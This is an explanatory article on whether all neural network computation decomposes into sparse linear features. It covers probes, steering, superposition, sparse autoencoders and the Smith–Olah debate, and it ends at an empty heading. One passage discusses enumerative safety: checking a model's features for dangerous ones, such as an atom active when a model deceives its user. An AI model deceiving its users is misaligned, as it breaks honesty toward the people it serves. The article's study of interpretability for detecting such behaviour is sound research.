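# The strong feature hypothesis: does all neural network computation decompose into sparse linear features?

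## What does it mean for a network to represent something as a direction?

The strong feature hypothesis says that every internal state of a neural network is a sum of a few fixed directions, each standing for one variable, and that the network computes only with those variables. A weaker version says only that some concepts have such directions. Both versions come from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what trained networks do from their internal workings, and both are usually called the "linear representation hypothesis". Hardly anyone used that phrase before 2022. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 2 new papers containing it in 2022 and 447 in 2025, and noted that much of this work assumes the hypothesis to justify a method and does not test it.

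### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a list of numbers. Each layer of the network then computes new lists from the old ones. The list for one token at one layer is called an *activation*. A list of $d$ numbers defines an arrow from the origin to a point in $d$-dimensional space, so an activation has a direction and a length in the ordinary geometrical sense. In GPT-2 small, one of seven models whose wiring Wang (2026) mapped in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, $d$ is 768.

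Most current language models are transformers. A transformer layer has two parts: attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Neither part replaces the activation it receives. Each computes an update and adds it, so that, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field,

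$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$. (The equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that one can mostly fold into the neighbouring weights.) Unroll them, and the activation at any layer is the token's initial vector plus everything that earlier heads and MLPs have added. Researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. A component "writes" to the stream when it adds a vector and "reads" from it when it takes the stream as input.

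An MLP reads its input $h$ through dot products. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1h+b_1)+b_2$, where the matrices $W_1$, $W_2$ and the offsets $b_1$, $b_2$ are learned in training and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Wang treats the MLP one neuron at a time. Neuron $m$ has a reading vector $r_m$ (a row of $W_1$) and a writing vector $w_m$ (a column of $W_2$). It computes the number $a_m = r_m \cdot h$, passes it through the nonlinearity $g$, and adds $g(a_m)\,w_m$ to the stream.

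The dot product is $r \cdot h = \|r\|\,\|h\|\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. For vectors of given lengths, it is largest when they point the same way and zero when they are at right angles. A neuron with weight vector $r_m$ therefore responds only to the component of $h$ along $r_m$, and changing $h$ at right angles to $r_m$ leaves its output unchanged. The next layer can read a variable that lies along a direction in a single step, which is one reason to expect networks to represent variables this way.

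The interesting directions need not be the coordinate axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) points out that one could multiply all word embeddings (the initial token vectors) by any invertible matrix $M$, multiply the weights that read them by $M^{-1}$, and get an identical model with completely different axes. Roughly the same is true of the residual stream. The axes inside an MLP do matter, because $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate separately. The paper reserves the word "neuron" for these axes, but even inside an MLP a feature need not line up with a neuron.

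A representation is linear if each feature $i$ has its own direction $W_i$ and features with values $x_1, x_2, \dots$ produce the activation $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$. The classic example is arithmetic on word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen", as if one could add and subtract gender. The features themselves can be arbitrarily complicated. Whether a sentence is sarcastic is surely a very nonlinear function of its words, but only the step from feature values to the activation has to be linear.

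It helps to have separate words for a direction and its meaning. An *atom* is a fixed direction in activation space, whether or not anyone can say what it stands for. A *feature* is the variable that the network is supposed to represent, and the network might represent it with an atom or in some other format.

### Reading a direction, and changing it

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model has a direction for favourable film reviews. The cheapest test is a *linear probe*. One collects activations from many reviews, labels each as favourable or not, and trains a classifier of the form

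$$\hat{y} = g(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $w$ is the probe's direction and $g$ converts the resulting number into a prediction. If the classifier does well on fresh reviews, the property is readable from the activations by the same operation that a neuron performs. "Well" needs a baseline, though, since a probe can sometimes fit labels that mean nothing. Hewitt and Liang's remedy from 2019, which Barez and colleagues recommend, is to train a second probe on random labels and report the gap between the two accuracies.

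A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the property, because activations also contain information that earlier layers computed and later layers don't use. Lee and colleagues therefore split the claim of linear representation in two. A claim about *formation* holds for a particular model, layer, feature and set of inputs if some linear readout predicts the feature with an average loss below a stated tolerance. A claim about *use* also requires that a specified change to that representation produce the matching change in the model's output.

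How well a probe can read a feature from activations doesn't always show whether those activations affect the model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, probes recover little about the count from the tokens that cover the objects, but replacing those tokens' activations with ones from another image flips the model's answer. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the same tokens, but the swap no longer affects the answer.

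To find out about use, then, one has to interfere. *Steering* adds a multiple of some vector to the activation while the model runs:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v.$$

A popular choice for $v$ is the mean activation over inputs that show a behaviour minus the mean over inputs that do not. *Ablation* goes the other way and removes whatever component the activation has along a direction $w$:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h\cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\,w.$$

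After this, $w \cdot \tilde{h} = 0$ for every input. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) introduces a gentler option called directional activation patching, in which we run the model on a second input with the opposite property and copy only the activation's component along the direction into the original run.

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), ablation suggests that a direction is necessary on the inputs tested, and steering suggests that it is sufficient in a given context. Both qualifiers are needed because another part of the network might compensate for the ablation on different inputs, and a steering vector can produce a behaviour while bypassing the computation that normally produces it.

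*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports a fairly clean case, in which adding a direction from layer 40 of an 80-layer model made the model's responses derail. Projecting the direction out at all 80 layers reduced derailed responses from 21 of 50 to 9 of 50, and from 23 to 5 when the direction was fitted on the other half of the items. The ablation covered every layer because later layers can write the component back if it is removed at only one. Ablating a random direction as a control changed the wording of most responses but left the behaviour in place, so the reduction was not simply due to disturbing the network. The remaining derailed responses suggest that the direction accounted for most of the behaviour, but not all of it.

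Ablating a direction may not remove the property it encodes, which makes the results easy to misread. Suppose a network stores the same number $y$ twice, so that $h = (y, y)$. A probe along the first axis reads $y$ perfectly. Ablating that axis leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe along the second axis still reads $y$ perfectly. If later layers read only the first axis, performance collapses even though the information is still there. If they read only the second, performance doesn't change even though the model depends entirely on $y$. *Refit the Probe* (2026) found something similar on Dyck, a task about correctly nested brackets. Removing the probe's direction reduced the model's accuracy by nearly a third, but a refitted probe did as well as before. An easy check is to train another probe after the ablation to see whether the property is really gone.

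### More directions than dimensions

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, and 768 seems few for everything a language model has to represent. In *superposition*, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly at right angles, which causes some interference between the features. Others had speculated about this before, but the idea took its present form when Elhage and colleagues built a toy model, a tiny network in which superposition can be observed.

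The features in the model are artificial. Each of $n$ values $x_i$ is zero with probability $S$ (the sparsity) and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, a set of lecture notes, gives the presence of a dog's head in a photograph as a realistic counterpart: the value is zero for most photographs and positive for a few. The network squeezes the $n$ values into $m < n$ numbers, $h = Wx$, and then tries to get them back with the same matrix transposed:

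$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction for feature $i$. Multiplying by $W^\top$ takes the dot product of $h$ with every direction in turn, so before the ReLU the reading for feature $i$ is

$$\|W_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (W_i \cdot W_j)\,x_j + b_i.$$

The first term is the signal. The sum is *interference*, the error in reading one feature caused by other active features whose directions overlap with it. Training minimises the squared error $\sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$, where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$.

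The smallest interesting case is three features in a plane. Take three unit directions 120 degrees apart,

$$u_1 = (1, 0), \quad u_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad u_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),$$

so that any two have dot product $-\tfrac12$, and set $b = 0$. (For three equally important and equally sparse features, this triangle is the best arrangement.) If only the first feature is active, with value 1, then $h = u_1$ and the three readings are $(1, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$. ReLU turns the negative ones into zero and returns $(1, 0, 0)$, which is exactly right. Three features fit in two dimensions at no cost.

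With the first two features active, $h = u_1 + u_2$. The readings are $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, -1)$, and ReLU returns $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$. The output identifies the right features but understates both by half, because their directions point partly against each other. With all three active, the directions cancel and $h$ is zero, the same as when no features are active, so the network cannot distinguish the two cases.

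The triangle arrangement is useful only if features are rarely active together. Suppose each feature is active independently with probability $p$, and always has value 1 when active. The squared error is $\tfrac12$ when two features are active and 3 when all three are, so the average error is $\tfrac32p^2(1-p) + 3p^3$. Giving two features a dimension each and dropping the third has an average error of $p$. At $p = 0.05$, the triangle's error is about 0.004, compared with 0.05 for dropping a feature. At $p = 0.5$, the triangle's error is the larger of the two, at 0.56 compared with 0.5.

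The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained follow the same logic. With five features of unequal importance, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network represents the two most important features at right angles and ignores the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity it stores four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 per cent it stores all five as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, superposition never helps at any sparsity, because nothing removes the interference. In the pentagon, some neighbouring directions have positive dot products, and ReLU alone doesn't remove the interference they cause. The network therefore also uses a slightly negative bias $b$, which pushes small false readings below zero.

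The number of directions that can be nearly at right angles to one another, within some fixed tolerance, grows exponentially with the dimension $d$. Wang notes that the average of $\cos^2\theta$ for two random directions is exactly $1/d$. In GPT-2 small, this makes a typical overlap about 0.036, compared with 0.5 in the triangle. But interference accumulates, and if a hundred other features were active at strength 1 along random directions, the reading of any one feature would typically be off by about 0.36, so sparsity matters here as well. Elhage and colleagues leave open how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

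### Sparse autoencoders

In the toy model, the experimenter invents the features and can look up their directions in $W$. For a real language model, we have only the activations and have to infer a set of directions that might have produced them. With more directions than dimensions, this problem has no unique answer. The three arrows of the triangle sum to zero, so the activation $u_1$ can be written as $1u_1$, as $2u_1 + u_2 + u_3$, or in general as $(1+t)u_1 + tu_2 + tu_3$ for any $t$. The first answer uses one direction and the others use two or three, so we can single it out by assuming sparsity, which we didn't need when the directions were at right angles.

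A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that learns such a decomposition from a large sample of activations. Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, give the standard form, here with $h$ for the activation:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

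The first equation, the encoder, turns the $d$ numbers of $h$ into a longer list $f$, often several times as long, in which most entries should be zero. The second, the decoder, rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$. Those columns are the atoms, and together they form the *dictionary*. One entry of the dictionary, with its activation value $f_i$ on a given input, is a *latent*. Each latent has a row of the encoder, which is applied to the activation much as a probe is, and a column of the decoder, which can serve as a steering vector.

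Training minimises

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1,$$

that is, the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, with $\lambda$ setting the exchange rate between the two. The obvious penalty would be the number of non-zero entries in $f$, but that count is flat almost everywhere and gives gradient descent (training by many small corrections to the weights) nothing to follow. The sum of absolute values, $\|f\|_1$, stands in for it. The substitute has side effects. An SAE could lower the penalty without becoming any sparser by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening the decoder columns to match, so practitioners usually fix the columns at length 1. And since the penalty falls on size as well as number, it pulls down the value of latents that ought to be strongly active, an effect known as shrinkage.

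A *top-k* SAE avoids the penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest entries of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}$, sets the others to zero, and trains on reconstruction error alone. This controls sparsity exactly, without the shrinkage of latent activations that the penalty causes. But researchers have to choose $k$ (values from 32 to 150 are common, according to Barez and colleagues), and every activation gets the same number of latents, regardless of how complex the text is.

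With either rule some of the activation is usually left over. Writing $d_i$ for the decoder columns and $e = h - \hat{h}$ for this remainder,

$$h = \sum_i f_i d_i + b_{\mathrm{dec}} + e.$$

This equation is true of any dictionary, even a useless one, because $e$ is defined as whatever makes it true. It becomes a claim about the network only if we add that few of the $f_i$ are non-zero and that the later layers do not use $e$.

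## What does the strong version claim that the weak version does not?

Researchers often state the linear representation hypothesis in a single short sentence: neural networks represent features as directions in activation space. That sentence leaves open how many features it covers. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, split it into two claims. In the weak version, atoms represent "some or many" of the features that a network uses. In the strong version, they represent "all (or the vast majority of)" them. (Lewis Smith was on Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team and worked on sparse autoencoders himself, though the essay gives his own views and not the team's.)

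One clear example is enough to show that some features have atoms, but examples alone cannot show that all of them do. Smith doubts that the successes so far are even strong evidence for the broader claim. The features found so far may be typical of how networks handle information, or they may only be the ones that fit what researchers already expected. He called the weak version well supported. When a few readers were unconvinced, he replied that one can often find uncontroversial examples of a linear direction, but granted that getting from there to his wording of the weak version is a bit of a leap.

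The later *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) uses "some concepts" in the weak version and "all" in the strong one, without Smith's parenthesis about the vast majority. Lee and colleagues also drop the parenthesis. One well-established exception would refute a claim about all features, but to test a claim about the vast majority, we would have to compare the number of exceptions with the total number of features, which nobody knows for any large model.

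The weak version has the opposite problem, because hardly anything could refute it. Lee and colleagues note that whenever a feature turns out not to have an atom, a defender can reply that it wasn't one of the "some" features the claim covers. Positive results don't add much support either, because two studies may use the same name for different features. In one of their examples, one team studied gender as the step from "king" to "queen", and another studied it as bias in sentences about nurses. They recommend limiting each claim to one feature at one place in one model. The strong version then becomes an enormous list of such claims, plus the claim that the list is complete, which studies of single features don't establish, however many there are.

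### Atoms and their meanings

Smith distinguishes atoms from features, which makes it easier to notice that much SAE research assumes each atom stands for one simple thing a person can recognise in isolation, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or Arabic text. Smith calls this *monosemanticity*. The assumption is not about directions, and Smith argues that the strong version could be true without it.

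Smith's example is a loop counter in a program. Suppose that a network repeats some internal step three times and keeps count along a direction $c$, so that the activation contains $c$, then $2c$, then $3c$. The counter is an atom with a definite function, but it matches no property of the input or the output. Someone who looked only at the texts on which it was active would have little chance of working out what it did without first understanding the procedure. Smith believes that researchers have observed a feature for the "nth item in a list", but he sets it aside because the model builds up that count over many tokens, which makes it a property of the text. He doesn't claim that language models contain loop counters, but he sees no reason why they shouldn't, unless a single pass through a transformer can only do shallow computations.

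A variable can also have a clear meaning without having an atom. Suppose a network represents French text with a two-dimensional vector of length 2 and any other text with one of length 1, while the vector's angle carries unrelated information. No direction represents whether the text is French, because the vectors for both kinds of text point in every direction. If the two kinds are equally common and the angles are evenly spread, the best linear probe is right two-thirds of the time, compared with half for guessing, while the vector's length always gives the right answer.

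Monosemanticity is hard to define precisely because it depends on what counts as one meaning. "Dog" could be a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and it is unclear whether "greyhound" is simpler than "dog". A network might have separate atoms for "dog" and "greyhound", or it might represent breeds as variations on one atom. Smith doubts that the world divides naturally into simple concepts that would settle the matter.

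Meaning may also vary with context. In small Pythia models, Smith found SAE latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in sentences with relative clauses. But when he looked at the texts across the whole dataset that most activated these latents, many seemed to have a more specific role. If a latent's meaning is its use in the network, as he puts it, following Wittgenstein, then its strongest examples aren't enough to determine what it does in a particular computation. Yet researchers often judge a dictionary by how many of its latents a person can explain from such examples. A low score could mean that the latents play no real part in the network, or only that they have no convenient interpretation.

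Barez and colleagues define a "feature" as any representation that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept, and in their strong version linear features are the best way to represent all concepts. A variable for which people have no concept is not a feature under this definition, so the network could store it in any format without making the claim false. Smith's version also covers that variable, because it is about the features that the network uses.

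If the strong version and monosemanticity both hold, a large enough catalogue of labelled atoms would completely describe the model. The catalogue could still be complete without monosemanticity, but most of its entries could be uninterpretable. If monosemanticity held without the strong version, part of the computation might be missing from the catalogue even if every entry were interpretable.

### An equation that fits any network

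The strong version starts from the sparse autoencoder's equation, in which the atoms $d_i$ have strengths $f_i(x)$ on the input $x$, $b$ is a constant and $e(x)$ is the remainder:

$$h(x) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x)\,d_i + e(x).$$

Any activations satisfy this, even if $e(x)$ must be zero, because one can take the coordinate axes as atoms and the coordinates as their strengths. Barez and colleagues write their strong version as $h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i\phi_i$, where each $\alpha_i$ can be any real number. On its own, this formula also fits any activations. Requiring that few of the strengths be non-zero rules out using the coordinate axes this way, because in GPT-2 small nearly all of the 768 coordinates would normally be non-zero.

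But a sparse dictionary can be just as uninformative. If we collect a million activations, scale each to length 1, and use them as the atoms, we can reconstruct the $i$th activation exactly by setting $f_i$ to its original length and all the other strengths to zero. This gives perfect sparsity and perfect reconstruction for any network, and would do the same for a table of random numbers. Smith takes the point from Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, who noted that the limit of an ever wider SAE is uninteresting for this reason. Sharkey and colleagues make the same observation about enlarging dictionaries to reduce their error.

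To make a claim about the network, we must require the atoms to stay fixed across inputs, including inputs not used to find them. A dictionary with one atom per data point fails this requirement on new text. We can't list every text in advance, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ ten-token texts.

The remainder must also have no functional role. If $F$ stands for everything that the network computes from this layer onwards, then leaving out the remainder should make almost no difference to the result:

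$$F(h(x)) \approx F(h(x) - e(x)).$$

This is how Smith understands the picture that researchers took from *Toy Models of Superposition*: whatever the atoms can't explain works like noise.

The last condition is that later layers act on the strengths $f_i$. Leaving aside what attention brings in from other tokens, we can write the strength of atom $j$ at the next layer as

$$g_j = G_j(f_1, \dots, f_n).$$

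The strong version is about the format in which a network stores its variables, so $G_j$ may be nonlinear. Once the remainder has no role, some function $G_j$ always exists, since it could be a table with one row for each data point. The condition rules something out only if it requires the same $G_j$ to keep working when we change one strength or combine atoms in a way that the sample didn't include. With one atom per data point, the table would fail this requirement, because switching on two atoms would add two unrelated activations, and the table has no row for the sum.

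Less extreme dictionaries can fail in the same way. Smith imagines a model that represents coloured shapes by combining one of three colours with one of three shapes. Six atoms are enough, and a red circle is $d_{\mathrm{red}} + d_{\mathrm{circle}}$. But an SAE with a larger dictionary might learn nine atoms instead, one for each combination.

The usual training penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the atoms' strengths, is lower for the nine-atom dictionary. If the six atoms have length 1 and are at right angles, they represent a red circle with a penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$. A single atom of length 1 pointing along $d_{\mathrm{red}} + d_{\mathrm{circle}}$ reconstructs the same activation with strength $\sqrt2$, so its penalty is about 1.41. Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, so nothing else in the training objective offsets the difference.

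The two dictionaries differ in whether they can represent new combinations. Suppose the sample contained no blue triangles. The six-atom dictionary has learned "blue" from the blue circles and "triangle" from the red triangles, so it can combine them to represent a blue triangle. The other dictionary has eight atoms, and every atom that contains blue also contains a circle or a square. Since latents can't be negative, no combination of these atoms gives a blue triangle. Smith compares this kind of dictionary with Funes, the Borges character who gives every number its own name and so never arrives at a number system.

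### Linear without being one-dimensional

The equation also assumes that each feature has exactly one direction. A month before Smith's essay, Chris Olah, who worked on *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave up this assumption. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), he wrote that the paper had conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Work on multidimensional features had prompted him to separate the two claims. He now wanted "linear representation" to mean only *mathematical linearity*, which has two parts.

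Olah calls one of them "composition as addition", meaning that when two features are present, their vectors add. If French text has the vector $(1, 0, 0)$ and a favourable review has $(0, 1, 0)$, a favourable review in French should have $(1, 1, 0)$. A network that used $(0, 0, 1)$ for the combination would break the rule, because neither of the original vectors would be part of the result.

The other is "intensity as scaling", where a stronger feature has a longer vector in the same direction. A lukewarm review might have $(0, 0.5, 0)$ and a glowing one $(0, 2, 0)$. The network that marks French by length breaks this rule, since doubling the vector for an English text would turn it into the vector for a French one.

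A feature can satisfy both rules and still need more than one dimension. Suppose a network represents the wind by its speed $s$ and its bearing $\theta$ as

$$s\,(\cos\theta, \sin\theta).$$

A wind towards the north-east is about $(1.41, 1.41)$ at speed 2 and about $(2.83, 2.83)$ at speed 4, which is twice as long and in the same direction. If rain has its own third axis, the same wind at speed 2 with rain is $(1.41, 1.41, 1)$. Each bearing has its own line outwards from the origin, which Olah calls a "ray", so no single direction represents the wind as a whole. A change of bearing moves the vector at right angles to the ray.

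The wind could also be described as two one-dimensional features, an east-west component and a north-south component. Olah accepts that any multidimensional feature can probably be split this way, but he thinks it is more natural to keep it whole if the values in between mean something, for instance if a network places midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. The choice of axes is also arbitrary if the network treats north-east no differently from north.

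Probing and steering can't easily distinguish the two cases. A probe for north-easterly winds would find the north-east ray, and adding a vector along that ray would push the activation towards a north-easterly wind, just as if "north-easterly" were a feature with its own atom. Anthropic's note uses this to argue that the results usually cited for the linear representation hypothesis still hold under the changed definition, because they were about mathematical linearity. By the same reasoning, those results don't show that features are one-dimensional.

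In the equation, the change replaces $f_i(x)\,d_i$ with $s_i(x)\,u_i(x)$, where $s_i(x)$ is the feature's intensity and $u_i(x)$ is a vector of length 1 from a fixed set $M_i$. If $M_i$ contains only one vector, the feature is an atom. For the wind, $M_i$ is a circle. If $M_i$ contains every vector of length 1, a single feature covers any activation, with the activation's length as its intensity. So the looser claim can also become empty, and it needs a limit on how many dimensions a feature may take, which the two rules alone don't provide.

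Olah considers mathematical linearity the deeper of the two claims. He expects most interpretability work to adapt with little change if some features are multidimensional, but if features don't add and scale, he thinks it is "back to the drawing board", and researchers would have to reconsider even how to think about a network's weights. He wasn't sure the definition would last, and suggested a possible third requirement, that a linear function should be able to recover a feature's intensity up to some noise.

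Sharkey and colleagues adopt addition and scaling as the two core claims of the hypothesis, and describe the requirement that features be one-dimensional as refuted. Since then, "all features are linear" has had two possible meanings: that every feature has an atom, or that features add and scale (mathematical linearity). A feature that forms a circle, for example, contradicts the first but is consistent with the second if it adds and scales properly.

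### Who held the strong version?

Smith wasn't sure that many researchers would defend the strong version if someone spelled it out, and he expected most to have more careful views. But he objected that their plans depended on the strong version anyway. He didn't think he was attacking a straw man, and cited a figure Olah and colleagues had published in July 2024, which he could only read as a statement of the strong hypothesis.

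His main example is a proposal for making AI systems safe by listing all of a model's features and checking that none is dangerous, often called *enumerative safety*. It appears in *Toy Models of Superposition* and in a later essay, *Interpretability Dreams*. The weak version is enough for finding one worrying feature, such as an atom that is active when a model deceives its user. Concluding that a model is safe because its list contains no dangerous features requires the strong version, since otherwise the danger might lie in something that has no atom. It also requires monosemanticity, because a checker who can't tell what an atom means can't judge it harmless. Even if both hold, the list must also be complete.

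Olah doubted that anyone could complete it. In the same issue of Anthropic's updates, he discussed an SAE that had found 13 million features. These included some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but the company's model Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street corners there. Since each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, he estimated that the SAE had missed at least a hundred times as many features as it had found, and perhaps far more. He thought many might be too rare for any SAE ever to find, and called them the "dark matter" of neural networks.

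Smith objects to the argument's step from what Claude knows to how many features it has. That step works only if a network has to devote a linear representation to each thing it knows. Smith thinks a network might know some things only tacitly, in the way it behaves, with no separate internal state for them. In that case, part of the dark matter would not be hidden features, and a larger SAE would keep splitting up the data without getting closer to a full list of features.

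Smith reviewed the essay himself when it came up for annual review on LessWrong, the forum that hosts it, at the end of 2025. He thought he had been too cautious, and that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title. He considered one objection fatal to any version that includes monosemanticity. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, how does the feature understand the concept? One can answer that a feature needn't understand anything because its meaning comes from what later layers do with it, but this contradicts monosemanticity's assumption that a feature has meaning in isolation.

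In the review, Smith says that the view he had attacked, which he also calls "SAE realism", was once extremely widespread in interpretability but had since become much less so. He says people still find SAEs valuable for exploring and debugging models, but more as an approximation than as a way to discover a model's true variables. Smith is not a neutral judge of whether his own essay was right, but others have also adopted more modest views. Barez and colleagues call the linear representation hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings rather than a universal law.

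In the review, Smith also identifies a version he finds easier to defend, in which atoms are the main format of a network's internal states, without assuming that they have meanings a person could recognise. Neither the objection about understanding nor the loop counter example applies to this version, though Smith is still sceptical of it.

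## What would count against the strong version?

Researchers can use dictionaries, interventions and studies of circuits (the parts of a network that together carry out a task) to check the conditions that the strong version sets. If a check fails, the strong version may be false, but it may instead be that an assumption often made alongside it is false, or that the method missed atoms the network has.

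### What each version predicts

If a network used a fixed set of atoms, it would have a correct dictionary. SAEs trained from different random starting weights should then find the same atoms, at least once they are wide enough to hold them all. Smith made this point in the comments under his essay, and suggested that an SAE's results might change abruptly as its settings passed the right values. He knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models.

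Two training runs that learn the same atoms in a different order still agree on the dictionary. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that mixing the atoms in a dictionary $W$ with any invertible matrix $B$ can be undone in the strengths $x$, since $(WB)(B^{-1}x) = Wx$. Penalizing each strength separately removes most of this freedom, leaving only changes of order and sign. If two runs still learn different atoms, there may be no correct dictionary, or training may just have got stuck in different places.

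The remainder $e$ is just as hard to interpret. If the output changes when we replace $h$ with $h - e$, the network uses something in the remainder, but this may be ordinary atoms that didn't fit in the dictionary. The remainder counts against the strong version only if it contains a variable that further atoms can't capture.

For circuits, the test is whether the feature strengths are enough to determine the next layer's features. If two activations have the same strengths but different remainders, and everything attention brings in from other tokens is the same, the next layer's features should match. The strong version allows these features to be nonlinear functions of the strengths. This answers a reader of Smith's essay who asked whether MLPs were already an obvious exception because they are nonlinear. For example, a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(f_1 + f_2 - 1)$ from two features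 with values 0 or 1 is active only when both are present. Its output is nonlinear but depends only on $f_1$ and $f_2$.

Raising $f_1$ from 0 to 1 changes the same neuron's output by 1 if the second feature is present and by 0 if it is absent. The formula predicts this dependence on context. An intervention's effect counts against the strong version only if it depends on something other than the feature strengths.

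An intervention can also fail because the researcher added the wrong vector. Suppose a network stores two numbers as

$$h = x\,(1, 0) + y\,(1, 1).$$

The atom for $y$ is $(1,1)$, but the probe that reads $y$ is $(0,1)$, because $(0,1)\cdot h = y$. Adding the atom to the activation raises $y$ by 1 and leaves $x$ alone. Adding the probe's vector also raises $y$ by 1, but it lowers $x$ by 1, since $(0,1) = (1,1) - (1,0)$ and $(1,0)$ is the atom for $x$. Yao and colleagues object that researchers routinely treat probes and steering vectors as the same kind of direction because computers store both as lists of $d$ numbers. Under the change of coordinates $h \mapsto Ah$, a steering vector $v$ becomes $Av$, while a probe $w$ must become $A^{-\top}w$ to give the same readings. A side effect from steering with a probe's vector is therefore weak evidence against the hypothesis.

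In the table, "both forms" means Smith's form of the strong version, in which each feature has one direction, and the looser form that follows from Olah's amendment, in which features only need to add and scale.

| | Dictionaries | Circuits | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong version predicts** | One stable set of atoms, with a remainder that the network doesn't use | The atoms' strengths are enough to compute the next layer's features | Changing one strength has the effect calculated from all the strengths, in every context |
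| **Weak version predicts** | Some atoms recur, and the remainder may matter | Some steps run on atoms, and others may not | Some directions have the expected effect in some contexts |
| **Refutes both forms of the strong version** | The network uses a variable that doesn't add or scale | The next layer depends on such a variable | The effect of a change depends on such a variable |
| **Refutes only one-dimensionality** | A used feature fills a plane and doesn't split into independent directions | A step needs the whole plane, for instance to rotate a vector in it | No single direction controls the feature, but moving within the plane does |
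| **Refutes only monosemanticity** | Stable atoms that nobody can interpret | An atom with a clear role and no outside meaning, such as a loop counter | A predictable effect that fits no single human concept |
| **Counts only against the method** | Runs disagree, or a larger dictionary removes the harmful error | A better dictionary restores the prediction | The added vector also moved other features |

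### What a counterexample has to show

Let $U$ be the set of features that a network uses, and let $L(f)$ mean that feature $f$ has an atom. The two versions are then

$$\text{strong: } \forall f \in U,\; L(f) \qquad\qquad \text{weak: } \exists f \in U,\; L(f).$$

One feature in $U$ without an atom is enough to refute the strong version. Refuting the weak version would require checking every feature in $U$ and finding that none has an atom.

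To refute the claim that all of a network's computation decomposes into sparse linear features, someone has to show both that the network uses $f$ and that $f$ has no atom. A failed linear probe is evidence only about the second. It can be decent evidence, because finding the best linear classifier with the usual loss is a convex problem, which has no suboptimal local minima. If a probe does badly despite plenty of data, there is probably no good direction for those labels.

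A probe may fail because the person who chose its labels picked a concept the network doesn't use. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish between starting from a network's parts and working out what they do, and starting from a human concept and looking for a part that matches. The second approach can fail because networks often solve problems in unfamiliar ways. For example, some image models identified fish by the fingers of the people holding them. If a probe for fins failed on such a model, we would learn nothing about how the model stores its variables, because it may never have had one for fins.

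As evidence, failed steering has the same limitation. Another reader of Smith's essay, who had just co-written a large study of steering vectors, reported that steering worked badly for many concepts. He took this as weak evidence against the strong version, though he admitted the conclusion wasn't rigorous. The concepts came from a set of evaluation questions, and the models may not have had a variable for each one.

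The same reader doubted that existing techniques could distinguish between the strong version being false and its being true with atoms that nobody can interpret. Smith thought researchers could tell these cases apart by finding a structure that clearly serves an algorithmic function but doesn't fit a description in terms of atoms. This avoids the problem with human labels, because the researcher starts from something the network demonstrably does. Smith thought newly reported circular features already showed that the one-dimensional picture was incomplete, although a defender could probably accommodate them by adding "epicycles". He admitted that it is difficult to design an experiment that tests the hypothesis on its own, and thought that designing one should be a higher research priority.

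A counterexample to one version of the hypothesis may not refute another. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls it "almost certainly false" that transformer language models encode all features as "linear, universal, scalable, disentangled directions". A single feature that was not universal would refute this strong claim, even if every feature had an atom.

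### Testing one feature at a time

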